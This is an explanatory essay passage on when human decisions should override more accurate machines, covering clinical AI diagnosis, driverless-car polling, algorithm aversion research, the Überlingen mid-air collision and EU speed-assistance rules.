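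Few studies have measured whether patients end up healthier. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently.

This mainly makes the size of the systems' advantage uncertain, and none of it is evidence that doctors would do better in a real clinic.

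### Whether a doctor's review lowers accuracy

Most hospitals and regulators assume that an accurate system with a doctor checking it must be safer than the system alone. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors reject this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that the medical journal JAMA published in August 2026. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

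1. AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving and doctors who rely on it lose skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. So for these tasks, AI alone will probably soon give better care than doctors with or without AI.

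The evidence cited for the third step is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that in the 52-study review, teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine is more accurate. This tendency seems to be strongest among highly trained experts. The other is loss of skill, which researchers have already observed in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

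If a doctor's review leaves accuracy unchanged, patients lose only time and money, and hospitals can keep the review for other reasons. It harms patients' health only if it makes the result worse. The Vaccaro meta-analysis suggests that it does, but most of its experiments were not medical. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the 52-study review also found that AI generally helped doctors, and that teams did better when doctors considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of doctors using language models and found that the combination did not always beat AI alone, but they consider the evidence highly uncertain.

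Some of the clearest support for the essay comes from older results that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than doctors with ordinary references, who scored 74%. On the five cases about what to do next, however, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

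Emanuel and his co-authors admit that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance on cases with unusual features. Two of them also have financial interests in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the third step false.

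### Medicine as more than a set of tasks

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, disagrees with the essay. In the same week it released a framework that lists doctors' lasting responsibilities as human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" He thinks it isn't and calls medicine an art.

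Whyte is surely right that medicine includes more than diagnosis, but this is a better argument for having doctors than for letting them overrule the system's diagnosis. A doctor can comfort a patient and explain what a tumour means for the next year of his life while still accepting the system's reading of the scan.

The reply is stronger where the other parts of medicine affect the decision itself. A patient may admit to a doctor he trusts that he stopped taking his pills, and the diagnosis may depend on knowing that. But this advantage may be smaller than doctors think. In a study of 159 simulated consultations described in Medical Economics, doctors judging the consultations rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors.

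Suppose a system recommends an operation that gives a violinist the best chance of living another ten years but will probably damage the nerves in her hand. Her doctor knows that she would rather have eight years with the violin, so he recommends something else. He has overruled the system without claiming to be more accurate, because he was following her wishes while the system was optimising for survival. This defence fails if he only guessed at her wishes, and it would no longer apply if the system asked her about them and took the answer into account.

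### Doctors as the last safeguard

A different criticism comes from doctors who don't want the job of catching a machine's errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to write a justification and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

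A missed cancer might ruin a doctor's career, but a needless biopsy rarely does. She therefore has a reason to go along with the tool even when her own judgement is better, and the hospital can still record that a human reviewed the case.

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. In the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and often can't see how a system reached its answer. They agree with Emanuel and his co-authors, writing in JAMA, that doctors are unreliable checkers. Emanuel's group concludes that the best systems should work alone, while Toro-Tobon's group concludes that a doctor's signature shouldn't count as protection. These conclusions are compatible. If doctors can't reliably catch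 errors, their review won't make an unsafe system safe, so a hospital needs evidence about the system itself before using it.

### Rules for disagreement

Hospitals that use both doctors and diagnostic systems need a rule for when they disagree. They could require the doctor to defer. If the system is more accurate, this produces more correct diagnoses than always following the doctor. But a strict version would make the doctor prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to if the system failed to account for the allergy listed in the chart. A sensible version would let her overrule the system when she can point to a specific error.

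Letting the doctor overrule the system for any reason is closest to what most hospitals do now. It allows her to catch the system's obvious errors and leaves one person clearly responsible. It also allows her to overrule the system when she is confident but wrong, and if the system is accurate, these cases may well be the majority of her overrides.

The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose using the system's diagnosis as a second opinion on the doctor's. If the two match, the doctor goes ahead, and if they differ, another doctor gives an opinion. Human experts then spend extra time only on the disputed cases. But two doctors with the same training may make the same mistake, and the second may be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

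Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) suggest treating disagreement between the doctor and the system as information. In the earlier example of a system that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who is right 80% of the time, the two agree in 74% of cases and are right in 97% of those. When they disagree, the system is right only 69% of the time. The doctor learns from a disagreement that the case is harder than it looked, and she can repeat a test, look at the scan again or tell the patient that the diagnosis is uncertain. But if no further evidence is available and the decision can't wait, she still needs one of the other rules.

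Another approach is to divide the cases between AI and doctors beforehand. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that in a study of 227 radiologists, AI advice did not improve accuracy on average because the radiologists gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, therefore proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure. This would avoid most disagreements, but no human would notice when the system was confidently wrong.

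### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule much like Kempt and Nagel's, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. In a hospital it would work like this:

1. A doctor assesses the case without seeing the system's answer.
2. The system assesses the same case separately.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second doctor assesses the case, and her answer settles it.

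The researchers compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets were medical, on skin cancer and lesions in the colon, and the others included deepfakes, fake hotel reviews and predictions of rearrest. The researchers simulated the tree by taking answers from people who had worked without AI and calculating what the tree would have decided for every possible pair.

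The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The shares of correct final answers show that the difference came from how each method handled disagreements.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person saw the advice and decided | Second person broke the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% correct | 71% correct |
| AI was wrong | 80% correct | 47% correct |

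People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. A second person had no earlier answer to defend. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but the tree did considerably worse when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants human review mainly to protect against the AI's mistakes. If those mistakes are much more harmful than the doctors', the tree could be more accurate and still hurt more patients.

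It also takes more work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the disputed cases to the most experienced doctors. In the five datasets where they could measure this, the weakest third of people did 17 points better with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice. Results were slightly worse with a weak tie-breaker than with AI advice.

If everyone's errors are independent and both doctors are right with probability $p_H$ and the system with probability $p_A$, the accuracy of the tree is:

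$$p_H\,p_A + p_H(1-p_A)\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the system are both right. The second term covers cases where the system is wrong and the second doctor sides with the first doctor. The third term covers cases where the first doctor is wrong and the second doctor sides with the system. The table below applies the formula to doctors who are right 80% of the time. It assumes that a doctor who may overrule the system responds to advice as people did in the ten datasets.

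| Rule | System is right 90% of the time | System is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor works without the system | 80% | 80% |
| Doctor sees the advice and may overrule it | 85% | 86% |
| Second doctor breaks ties | 93% | 95% |
| Everyone follows the system | 90% | 97% |

With the weaker system, asking a second doctor gives the best result, so whether Emanuel and his co-authors' third step holds depends on how people and machines share the work. With the stronger system, even asking a second doctor makes the result worse. This happens once the system's odds of being right exceed the square of the doctor's odds. Doctors who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the system's odds would have to exceed 16 to 1, which means being right about 94% of the time.

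In practice the crossover probably comes sooner, because people in the ten datasets tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. The tree also did less well when the AI and the people differed greatly in skill. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and in three of the experiments where the AI also explained its answers, people who saw its advice did better than the tree.

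A doctor's freedom to overrule a more accurate system on a hunch is hard to defend to a patient. If the system is only somewhat better than doctors, the doctor can help the patient more by asking a colleague than by acting on a hunch. If it is much better, she should usually follow it unless she can point to something specific it missed, or unless overruling it is cheap and safe, such as ordering one more blood test.

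### When the patient disagrees

Patients can also reject the system. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save his life, so it would be strange if he couldn't refuse a diagnostic system. He may not want a company to have his medical history, or he may want someone who can answer for the decision, which is the claim Susienka defends. In the table's first column, refusing the system altogether raises his chance of a wrong diagnosis from 10% to 20%. The doctor should tell him this, but he is entitled to take the risk. She has to ask him before running the system, because she can't forget its answer once she has seen it.

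A patient's right to refuse the software doesn't give him an unlimited claim on a specialist's time. If a human diagnosis takes an hour longer, other patients have to wait that extra hour without having agreed to it. A hospital could reasonably offer him a later appointment. Human diagnosis may also get worse over the years if fewer doctors practise diagnosing without AI.

The opposite conflict may become more common. Suppose the system finds cancer, the doctor sees a harmless cyst, and the patient wants the biopsy. If he knows the system is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor, his request is rational, and the doctor can't answer it by appealing to her own autonomy. She should tell him about any specific evidence against the system's answer. If he still wants the biopsy, she can refer him to another doctor or perform it herself.

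Patients have a much stronger right to refuse treatment than to demand it. A doctor may turn down a request for antibiotics against a virus because they won't help the patient and their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that harm other people. An accurate system's recommendation supports a request much more strongly than a patient's hunch would, but it doesn't oblige a surgeon to perform an operation she believes will cripple the patient, or an insurer to pay for every recommended test.

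Infectious disease changes the argument because a patient's refusal can harm people who had no say in it, as with vaccination. Suppose a system flags a man as having infectious tuberculosis, and he rejects the diagnosis and the drugs. Under the harm principle, the state may consider compelling him, but the flag may be weak evidence. In the earlier example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, a person flagged only by the system had a 6.5% chance of being ill. Isolating everyone it flagged would confine about 14 healthy people for each sick one. When a doctor with independent evidence also flagged the person, the chance was 83%. The man can therefore fairly demand another test before anyone confines him, and health officials have good reason to want one too.

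A patient who may be infectious can't fairly refuse all testing, because a missed infection would put other people at risk. If tests confirm that he is infectious, officials can require him to stay away from others. As long as he does, he endangers nobody else, so the only reason left to force drugs on him is his own good, which Mill's principle rules out as a justification.

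## What people say and show they will accept

Mill, Waldron and the other writers disagree about which human decisions a society should protect. Whether a society will protect them depends on what its members want, and why they want it matters as much as how many of them do. If most people voted to keep human drivers on the road because they thought humans drove more safely, they wouldn't be accepting worse decisions for the sake of autonomy.

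Someone who wants to keep a human decision may have any of three reasons, or a mixture of them.

| Reason | Example | What might change the person's mind |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts that the machine is better | "Driverless cars crash more" | Better evidence, or a ride in one |
| She believes it is better but still wants human control | "It's safer, but I want to drive" | Learning how much harm this does to others |
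| She objects on other grounds | "Taxi drivers will lose their jobs" | Compensation for the drivers |

Only a person with the second reason knowingly accepts harm for the sake of autonomy. The reasons can also affect each other, since someone who loves driving may be slow to believe crash statistics that threaten it.

### Doubts that the machine is safer

Doubt is the easiest of the three to find in American polls. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (May 2026) asked 1,112 adults which type of car was safer.

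| Question | Human driver | Driverless car | No difference or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer to ride in now, compared with an average driver | 65% | 7% | 27% |
| Safer to ride in now, compared with your own driving | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| Safer to meet at a crosswalk now | 61% | 11% | 27% |
| Safer to ride in 50 years from now | 34% | 30% | 36% |

When YouGov asked what would happen if driverless cars became widespread, 34% of respondents expected more deaths and injuries and 21% expected fewer. The rest expected no difference or weren't sure. Waymo's crash record on city streets suggests that driverless cars are safer, so many of those who expect more harm are probably mistaken. But they think a driverless car would give them less safety as well as less control, so they aren't trading one for the other.

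In a September 2025 poll by The Argument, 41% wanted their city or town to ban self-driving cars and 28% wanted to allow them. People who favoured a ban mostly cited safety and trust. A ban would itself limit autonomy, since it would stop people from choosing to let a machine drive them.

The wish to control one's own car can't explain all of the resistance. YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 adults to choose between a taxi with a human driver and a driverless one at the same price and convenience. Seventy-eight percent chose the human driver, and 9% chose the driverless taxi. Passengers don't drive either kind of taxi, so the respondents had no control of their own to protect. They may have thought the human driver was safer, since the question didn't say the two were equally safe, or wanted human drivers to keep their jobs.

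People's trust in driverless cars has not grown so far as the cars have spent more years on the road. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year. Drivers' trust that self-driving cars would prevent crashes fell over the period, while their trust in systems that steer and brake with the driver still in charge rose. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car would malfunction, a larger share than worried about its price, hacking or data privacy. The foundation suspects that news coverage, such as reports of driverless taxis passing stopped school buses, has added to the doubts.

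People who have ridden in a driverless car are much less wary of them. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of these riders would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The riders were probably less wary to begin with, so the ride may explain only part of the gap.

YouGov's 2026 poll also provides a little evidence about behaviour. In it, 19% said driverless taxis operated in their city or town, and about one in six of those people had taken one. The others weren't necessarily refusing, since some may rarely take taxis.

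### How people lose confidence in machines

The algorithm aversion that Emanuel and his co-authors described in doctors might look like a taste for human control. The classic experiments suggest that it is mostly doubt. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five of them, and the first worked like this:

1. Participants played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They learned that a statistical model could forecast how well each student would do, using the same facts they would see themselves.
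2. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and how the students really did. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.
3. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus for ten more students.

In two other experiments, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. In another, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

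The model did better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and almost twice as large for the airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had watched both the model and a human, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Watching a human make larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

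The main explanation is that people lost confidence in the model when they saw it make mistakes, but barely lost confidence in the human. That belongs under the first reason, but it doesn't explain everything, because most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human. These people had a real preference for human judgement, though they didn't think they were giving up any accuracy for it. As with the taxis, people who had seen the model err also avoided it when the alternative was a stranger, so a wish to decide for themselves can't fully explain their choice.

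Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people tended to avoid algorithms partly because they assumed, often wrongly, that an algorithm can't learn from its mistakes as a person can. Emphasising that it can learn is therefore one way to reduce the aversion.

Other researchers have found the opposite of aversion. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or a person. They measured how far people moved towards it:

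$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Dietvorst's participants also started out more confident in the model than in human forecasters, and lost that confidence only after seeing the model make mistakes. People's preferences also depend on the subject. Logg and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people preferred book and joke recommendations from friends to those from a computer, and in which people who imagined being patients were more likely to follow advice to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

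In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the American public failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm in 45.1% of cases, and members of the military academy at West Point failed to do so in 44.4%, so the habit isn't confined to civilians. But these figures alone don't show that people would have followed a human adviser more readily.

Giving people a little control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) replicates the effect with 280 people. This might be because people value having some control, or because they think they can correct the algorithm's mistakes. Either way, the result suggests that some people who dislike driverless cars might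 accept one if they could choose the route or tell it to pull over. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 36% counted limited ability to adjust the route as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

### How much better a machine has to be

People often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. In the airline experiments, the model made about half as much error as the human forecasters, yet watching it perform still made people less willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that a large enough advantage would overcome this reluctance, since people would presumably choose a model that was always right. Halving the error wasn't enough in that task, and the experiments don't show how large a reduction would have been.

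A pollster could simply ask drivers how much safer than a human a car must be before they would let it drive. The answers would be hard to interpret, because a demanding answer can come from either the first reason or the second. Suppose average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance. Let $m$ be the number a driverless car would have, $h$ the number a driver believes she would have, and $v$ the number of extra crashes she would accept in order to keep driving. She hands over only if:

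$$m < h - v$$

One driver wrongly believes she is far better than average and would have only 30 crashes. She attaches no value to driving, so $h$ is 30 and $v$ is 0. Another knows she is average but loves driving so much that she would accept 70 extra crashes, so $h$ is 100 and $v$ is 70. Both would tell the pollster that the car must have at least 70% fewer crashes than the average driver. Evidence about her own driving might change the first driver's mind but would not change the second's.

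Many people seem overconfident in their own driving. When comparing human drivers with a driverless car, more people in YouGov's table rated themselves safer than rated the average person safer. Some of them are right about themselves, since careful drivers have fewer crashes.

Holding self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers can make sense. A software fault can affect every car that runs it on the same day, not just one car as a driver's misjudgement does. A good record so far may not include a failure on that scale, so someone who worries about one could reasonably want a margin of safety before the cars become common.

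### Control at other people's expense

Pollsters rarely ask about the second reason directly, but Kelley Blue Book, an American guide to car prices, has done so. *Despite Autonomous Vehicle Intrigue, Americans Still Crave Control Behind The Wheel* (2016) reports that 51% of respondents preferred to have full control of their vehicle even if it was less safe for other drivers, while 49% preferred safer roads for everyone even if that meant less control. In the same survey, 80% thought people should always have the option to drive themselves.

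Some of the 51% may have doubted that self-driving cars were safer, but not all of them could have, because 63% of respondents thought roads would be safer if self-driving cars were standard. The two groups add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have held both views. If the two answers had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 32%. The true figure was probably lower, because people who doubted the cars' safety were presumably more likely to want control.

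Even this is weak evidence about what people would accept. "Less safe for other drivers" could mean a few more minor collisions or thousands more deaths, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing control in a survey. Burt (2016) reports in *Many Americans Dismayed by Advent of Self-Driving Cars* that the 2,264 people in the sample were between 12 and 64 years old, so the survey included children too young to drive and left out drivers over 64.

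Later survey questions about control leave out the harm it could do to others. Kelley Blue Book's *Autonomous Vehicle Awareness Rising, Acceptance Declining* (2018) reports that 84% wanted the option to drive in a self-driving car, and that the share who thought fully autonomous roads would be safer had fallen by 18 percentage points in two years. In a related poll that year, about three-quarters of people thought fully autonomous cars needed testing on real roads, but 54% wanted the tests to happen in some other town.

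In the largest recent survey, a research centre hosted at the University of Texas questioned 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports that three in four want to be able to take control manually if something goes wrong. People who have ridden in a driverless car want this just as much as people who haven't, although riders are about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable. So greater trust doesn't seem to remove the wish for a manual override. But the words "if something goes wrong" make the override sound like a safety device, and a person can want one for emergencies without wanting to do the driving.

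In YouGov's 2026 poll, only 21% of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries. The second reason can therefore apply to no more than about a fifth of Americans now, since it requires holding that belief and still preferring human driving. The real share is probably much smaller, because many of that fifth presumably welcome the cars. But it could grow if more people come to accept the safety evidence, since some will drop their opposition but others may still want to drive. The Argument's writer has met people who already fear that the law will go straight from permitting driverless cars to requiring them.

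An experiment on investing comes closer to separating control from accuracy. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income and to choose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each adviser offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave advice the investor could reject or moved the money automatically. The researchers varied these features separately, in 16 combinations, and recorded the choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

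| Change | Effect on the average choice |
|---|---|
| Algorithm offers the high return instead of the low one | 2.4 points towards the algorithm |
| Human offers the high return instead of the low one | 2.1 points towards the human |
| Algorithm lets the investor decide | 0.5 points towards the algorithm |
| Human lets the investor decide | 0.7 points towards the human |

People cared about control, but much less than about money, and on average they showed no significant preference for either adviser. The comparison depends on the amounts, since a return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, and control might have mattered more if the returns had been 9% and 10%. Schaap and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 841 people, who weighed control against benefits differently in investing and dating. In the investment experiment, only the person who chose control bore the resulting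 loss, so the results can't show whether people would keep control if a stranger bore it.

### A study of conflicting values

A larger study put autonomy into conflict with other values. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults ten situations in which an AI assistant could respond in two ways. Each response favoured one of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy or equity. Participants saw every situation twice, the second time with the responses in reverse order, and the researchers counted only choices that stayed the same.

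Autonomy was the top value for 19% of participants, compared with 33% for safety and 23% for honesty. People chose autonomy in 54% of low-stakes trials and 46% of high-stakes trials. Only four of the ten situations involved autonomy, and people answered those four very differently, so the 46% figure doesn't show that nearly half of people would generally protect autonomy when a great deal is at risk.

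| User's request | Stakes | Chose autonomy | Who might be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a satirical sketch that uses stereotypes of men | Low | 74% | People the stereotypes offend |
| Design a drone with more range and carrying capacity | High | 55% | Others, if someone copies the design to do harm |
| Plan an alternative treatment after giving up chemotherapy | High | 38% | The user |
| Write a resignation letter after a bad day | Low | 36% | The user |

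Only the drone case involves a physical danger to third parties. A majority chose autonomy there, but the danger is remote because the user wants to deliver medical supplies, the engineering is already in textbooks, and someone else would have to misuse the design. Roughly 43% of participants chose autonomy both times, 35% chose safety both times, and about a fifth changed their answer when the order changed.

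The options don't match the commuter's case well. In the chemotherapy case, the alternative to "autonomy" is for the assistant to state the survival odds before helping, and the patient remains free to ignore them. Someone who chose that option may have believed that good information makes the patient's decision more autonomous. Mitic and colleagues asked how an assistant should treat a person's request, and nobody in the study had to choose between a human decision and a more accurate machine's. The results show that many Americans want AI systems to respect people's choices, but not how much harm to others people would accept for that.

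### Jobs, liability and companies

Many people object to driverless cars for reasons that have nothing to do with who makes better decisions. When YouGov asked in 2026 about the disadvantages of driverless taxis compared with ordinary ones, 59% chose job losses, as many as chose technical malfunctions. Another 49% chose the lack of human assistance, and 40% chose confusion about liability after an accident. People could choose as many disadvantages as they liked, so these figures don't show which would decide anyone's vote.

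Politicians also raise the issue of jobs. The Argument reports that at a hearing on Waymo, the Boston city councillor Julia Mejia objected to "creating an opportunity for people to choose to not support humans". Its writer also hears objections to large corporations, and thinks some people attack driverless taxis because they are angry about AI in general and can physically reach a car.

Someone who wants to keep human drivers to protect their jobs may well be accepting worse driving, but for the sake of the drivers' incomes rather than anyone's autonomy. Her objection to automated driving might disappear if the city paid the drivers enough to retrain or retire, but those payments would not help a commuter who wants to drive herself. Similarly, a clear law about who pays after a crash could satisfy someone who worries about liability.

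Objections to corporate power are harder to separate from autonomy. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. That is a claim to collective self-government. Residents could use their say to welcome driverless cars, keep them out or even restrict human driving, so supporting community control doesn't commit anyone to protecting the individual commuter's choice.

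### An experiment to isolate the wish for control

To find out how many people have the second reason, researchers would have to rule out the first and third and make somebody else pay for the choice. An experiment could do this with a simple task, such as identifying birds in photographs:

1. Each participant identifies the birds in 20 photographs. The researchers tell a stranger that he has $20 and will lose $1 for every mistake in the answers that count.
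2. The researchers mark the answers and show the participant two scores, her own and a machine's for the same photographs. Suppose she made four mistakes and the machine made two.
3. She chooses whose answers count. If she keeps her own, the stranger loses $2 more.

Both sets of answers already exist, so she has no reason to doubt that the machine did better. To deal with the third reason, the university would run the machine, and the researchers would explain that nobody's job or profits depended on the choice.

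She might still keep her own answers because she dislikes machines rather than because she wants to decide. Randomly assigning other participants to two more versions would separate these motives.

| Version | Worse answers (four mistakes) | Better answers (two mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Her own | A machine's |
| B | Her own | Another person's |
| C | Another person's | A machine's |

If people often choose the worse answers in A and B but rarely in C, they want their own decisions to take effect. If they often choose worse answers in A and C but rarely in B, they prefer people to machines. Only the first pattern would support the view that people accept harm to others to keep their own autonomy.

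The researchers could then vary how much money each mistake costs the stranger. If half the participants gave up their own answers once keeping them cost the stranger $5, then $5 would be a rough price for control. In another version, the participants would lose the money themselves. People who would give up only $1 of their own to keep their answers, but would let a stranger lose $5, would be treating the stranger's losses as less important than their own.

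Losing a few dollars is very different from being hit by a car, and few people care about identifying birds as much as some people care about driving. Researchers can't ethically put pedestrians in danger, but they could ask the same participants about driving, tell them the number of extra deaths among people outside the car, and check whether those who protected the stranger's money would also let the car drive.

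## Decisions that rules have taken from people, and decisions they reserve

Existing rules are better evidence than surveys of what a society will tolerate, because a government that lets people make dangerous decisions is accepting the resulting harm, whatever its citizens say. The rules are weaker evidence of why it does so, since legislators may leave a decision with people because they respect autonomy, distrust the technology or fear the voters.

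### The collision at Überlingen

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and an onboard system called TCAS is a last resort if they fail. The TCAS computers in nearby planes exchange signals and calculate when the planes will be closest. At high altitude, if that moment is about 35 seconds away and the planes are too close in height, the computers coordinate so that one crew hears a command to climb and the other a command to descend. In 2002, manuals and regulations conflicted on what a pilot should do if the controller ordered the opposite.

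On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had knocked out his main phone line and the visual alert that should have warned him of a conflict. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the sequence:

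1. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. At 43 seconds, the controller noticed the conflict and ordered the Tupolev to descend.
3. At 36 seconds, the Tupolev's crew got a TCAS command to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.
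4. At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his order. Ten seconds later he told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right, when it was on their left.
5. At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller was busy with a third plane.
6. At 8 seconds, the Tupolev's crew got a command to climb faster. The copilot again said that the system wanted them to climb.
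7. The planes collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

German investigators found that both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing's operator had taught its pilots to obey TCAS. Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If they had acted only on the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev when their paths crossed.

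A pilot's freedom to override TCAS is unusually dangerous because the system in each plane plans an escape on the assumption that the other crew will follow its own system's commands. Even a pilot with a sensible reason for disobeying can collide with a plane whose crew obeyed. The investigators thought TCAS should have priority over the controller because it issues commands only after the controller's efforts have failed, when there is no time to discuss the commands.

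A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS command was to climb. The pilots followed the controller and avoided a collision by diving abruptly, which seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators' recommendations reached the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, a few weeks after Überlingen. The agency adopted new rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's orders, unless doing so would endanger the plane. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command.

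The people at risk are mostly passengers, who have no say in the decision, and pilots hold their authority for the passengers' benefit. Pilots also didn't resist losing this decision. At a congressional hearing in 1992, a representative of the main American pilots' union asked for an emergency system that pilots would trust completely and obey "in a mandatory sense".

### Speed assistance in European cars

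The European Union has been much more cautious about taking decisions from drivers. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which finds the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If the driver goes too fast, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back against the accelerator or slow itself down. Under the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation, the driver must always be able to exceed the limit and to turn the system off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts.

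Legislators adopted the system because speeding kills people inside and outside the car, and they had estimates of how much less effective it would be if drivers could override it. The researchers Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate had predicted that a system that only advised drivers of the limit would prevent about 18% of fatal crashes in Britain, while one that made speeding impossible would prevent about 37%. These predictions are more than twenty years old, and many European cars do more than advise. But if the predictions are roughly right, letting drivers ignore the system means failing to save as many as half of the people it could save.

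Autonomy is only part of the explanation. Cameras misread signs and maps go out of date, so a car could enforce the wrong limit and slow down dangerously on a motorway. A driver may also need to speed up briefly to avoid danger. These are good reasons to let her accelerate past the limit for a few seconds, but weaker reasons to let her turn the system off for a whole journey, though constant false warnings would make drivers want to do so.

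The EU gives lorry drivers less freedom than car drivers. Since the 1990s, it has required heavy lorries to have limiters that hold them to about 90 kilometres an hour, and drivers may not switch them off. A fixed top speed is much easier to enforce reliably than a limit that changes from street to street, and a speeding lorry does more damage than a speeding car. But a limiter that held cars to each country's highest motorway limit would be just as easy to build, and the EU has never required one.

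### Vaccination and the right to refuse

Vaccination has raised the same conflict for much longer, though it involves no machine. A parent who refuses a recommended vaccine chooses an option with worse expected results. The risk falls partly on the child and partly on babies too young for the vaccine and people whose immune systems are too weak for it to work.

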